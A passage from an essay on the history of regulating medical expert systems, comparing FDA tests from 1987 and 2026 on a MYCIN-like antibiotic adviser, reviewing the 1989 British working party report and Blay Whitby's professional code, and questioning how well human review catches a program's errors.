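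The agency connects this rule with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. It distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the system gave no prompt. The 1987 test handled the second error badly. Today, software that analyses a patient's records and raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, counts as a device even though a doctor or nurse responds to the alarm.

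The FDA gives no limit in minutes or hours for what counts as time-critical. One of its examples is software that uses information such as daily heart rate to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need to go into hospital. Developers may therefore find it hard to tell whether a program is time-critical.

### A MYCIN-like adviser under both tests

Nobody sold MYCIN, so the FDA never had to classify it. But the 2026 guidance includes a similar example, a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA normally expects software to offer a list of options, because a single answer may direct the doctor's judgement instead of supporting it. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules.

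The table applies both tests to different versions of such an adviser.

| Version of the adviser | 1987 draft | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the one suitable antibiotic for a stable patient and explains why | Exempt | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Does the same for a patient with suspected meningitis who needs treatment at once | Probably exempt, since a doctor still prescribes | Regulated, because the doctor has too little time to review the advice |
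| Names an antibiotic without explaining why | Probably exempt, since the doctor can refuse | Regulated, because the doctor cannot review the basis |
| Diagnoses meningitis from an instrument's readings of spinal fluid | Unclear, since the program might count as part of the instrument | Regulated, because it analyses a signal |
| Starts the drug itself | Regulated | Regulated |

The second row matters most for MYCIN, because its users often could not wait for the laboratory. Regulation would have allowed a version for meningitis, but the company would have had to give the FDA evidence that it worked. The blinded trial with ten patients would have provided some of that evidence.

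For less urgent infections, MYCIN would have met part of the fourth condition. The FDA wants doctors to be able to follow a program's logic, and MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands displayed the rules it had applied to the patient. But the agency also wants the intended users to understand what the information means, and doctors could easily have mistaken certainty factors for probabilities. To judge a recommendation to use only penicillin, a doctor would also have needed to know that half of the specialists in the trial rejected it in a similar case.

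### The working party of 1989

The Council for Science and Society's working party, which identified the five sources of failure, produced the most thorough response in Britain, *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems* (Sherman, Sieghart and colleagues, 1989). The philosopher Margaret Boden chaired the group, which included the AI researchers Alan Bundy and Mike Sharples, the human-rights lawyer Paul Sieghart, the rabbi Julia Neuberger, and Mike Cooley, who had warned that computers were taking skill out of engineers' work. The other members were Sherman, Dawson and Hopson.

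The report covered finance, law, education, health and the military, and argued from three positions. *Will we let expert systems into our lives?* (Tebbutt, about 1988) traced these positions to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. The "believer" expected expert systems to improve justice, education and work, and to give individuals more power. The "social critic" accepted that the systems might work, but feared that they would strengthen those who already had power, and warned that people would accept a system's advice uncritically and think the system wiser than it was. The "disbeliever" thought many of the goals were unachievable because human knowledge is so hard to express formally.

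The working party gave the disbeliever little space. In the reviews by Ravetz and colleagues, J. A. G. Hawkins, who worked in industry, attributed this to the working party's members' own belief in the technology. Richard Thomas thought a longer argument from the disbeliever would have helped to show where people should not use expert systems. How much authority anyone should give a program depends partly on whether it can recognise a case outside its rules.

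The working party's members warned most strongly about systems that took consequential actions without a person's authority. Tebbutt listed missiles, power stations, unmanned battlefield vehicles and computers that traded with each other. If all the trading programs sold at once, the market would collapse. A battlefield system particularly worried the working party because nobody could test it under realistic conditions, so its users might discover a fault only in a war. Hawkins pointed out that conventional software carried the same risk. In 1980, the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare had already urged American military programmers not to use the programming language Ada for safety-critical work because he thought it was too complex to verify.

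The case for letting an expert system act alone was strongest when there was very little time to respond. Tebbutt asked whether a person could take in enough information to respond to a missile attack or a reactor approaching meltdown. The working party preferred a system that served as an assistant, ideally to someone already expert in the subject.

Its thirteen recommendations ranged from education and socially useful applications to industry standards and codes of practice. It also proposed legislation to prevent anyone from being misled about the nature of expert systems available to the public. Thomas called the recommendations sensible but often short-term. J. E. Nicholls of Oxford University, another of the reviewers in Ravetz and colleagues, found some of them too tentative, vague or impractical. He feared that developers would ignore the warnings in the rush to install new systems.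 Hawkins noted that the report said little about expert systems inside companies, which he expected to far outnumber public ones.

Thomas accepted the working party's finding that there were few dangerous applications, but wrote that the report would have been much more authoritative if it had been possible to specifically exclude safety-critical uses.

A seminar in Copenhagen in May 1988 had lent some support to Thomas's objection. Jerome Ravetz's review of its papers (Ravetz and colleagues) reported J. Robert Taylor's view that a few hundred rules were the most anyone could manage, and that these might cover only a few components of a large plant. Taylor's limit was too low, since Westinghouse soon had more than 10,000 rules for its power-station equipment. But Westinghouse's program only gave advice, and the plants kept separate protection systems. A complete ban would also have raised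 the question of whether advising a control-room operator counted as a safety-critical use. The nuclear specialists who met in Vienna had set a narrower limit, accepting systems that advised people but ruling out those that fully replaced them.

### Blay Whitby's code

The working party also presented a code of conduct for AI practitioners that Blay Whitby had written. He had served in the Royal Air Force, worked in industry and studied philosophy before joining a research centre at Brighton Polytechnic. In 1988 he published an article, *Professionalism and AI*, and a book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Handbook of Professionalism*.

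British researchers had begun to debate their responsibilities a few years earlier, largely because of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a missile shield. Many thought the shield could not work and had to decide whether to accept money for it anyway. The British Computer Society held a meeting on the question in December 1985, chaired by Boden.

Richard Ennals, who had spoken at that meeting, reviewed the handbook. He praised Whitby's calm analysis but thought the handbook did not prepare professionals for the decisions they would face. He wanted it to work through hard cases, such as who was to blame for a defective medical expert system, or what to do when managers used automation in ways that deskilled staff. In another case, a financial company made large profits by switching off the full explanations for ordinary users. A knowledge engineer who objected might lose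 their job, and Ennals wanted professionals who dissented to have a practical alternative.

Ennals also asked whether AI was a profession or just a collection of people who used the same technology for different purposes. The answer affected what a code could achieve, because knowledge engineers, unlike doctors, had no licence to practise that they could lose for breaking professional rules. The code therefore depended on engineers' consciences and on employers willing to let them follow it.

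Whitby was still arguing for professional standards in a 2019 talk to the British Computer Society, *AI, Ethics, and Professionalism*. By then others had also written codes, including the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which adapted its code from that of a larger computing society to "inspire and guide" people who work on AI.

### Was human review a demonstrated safeguard?

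Regulators in the 1980s assumed that human reviewers would catch a program's errors. This was reasonable, since a doctor who knew that cholera patients need fluids could have corrected MYCIN's advice. But according to Rudolph, the FDA exempted low-risk software because of the burden of regulation and a judgement about risk. He cited no study of how often doctors caught such errors.

Some of his colleagues did not rely on review alone. Mark Massi of the FDA told the same workshop that programs for interpreting heart traces worried the agency less if an appropriate physician checked the results. But doctors in general used these programs, so the FDA routinely asked for performance figures for every interpretation a program could give. The agency had also approved its first two computer systems for examining cervical smears in 1995, but only to recheck slides that people had already judged normal,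 so the computer's result could not influence that first judgement.

The 2016 law addresses one weakness of the old test by requiring that professionals can see the basis of the advice. In 1990, in the reviews by Ravetz and colleagues, Nicholls had argued that few users could evaluate a displayed chain of reasoning, and that displaying it would only make the system seem more correct. He offered no experiment to support this, and a specialist may well be able to judge a rule that a beginner cannot. But his objection still applies when a program gives a long and plausible explanation to someone who knows less about the subject.

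Users also missed programs' errors in the blood-bank and oil-well experiments, so urgency is not the only danger. The recent review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes human oversight as insufficient when clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, lack time to question the output, or receive too many recommendations.

The number of wrong recommendations that doctors follow depends heavily on the share they catch. Suppose a program advises on 10,000 patients and is wrong about 5% of them. If doctors catch 90% of the 500 wrong recommendations, they will act on 50. If they catch half, they will act on 250, even with the same program and the same legal right to overrule it.

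The FDA now says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review a program's advice in practice. A developer could include deliberate errors in such a test, as Qazi and colleagues did in their trial, and count how many the users caught. Neither the 1987 exemption nor the present one requires a developer to show that users catch any particular share of a program's mistakes.
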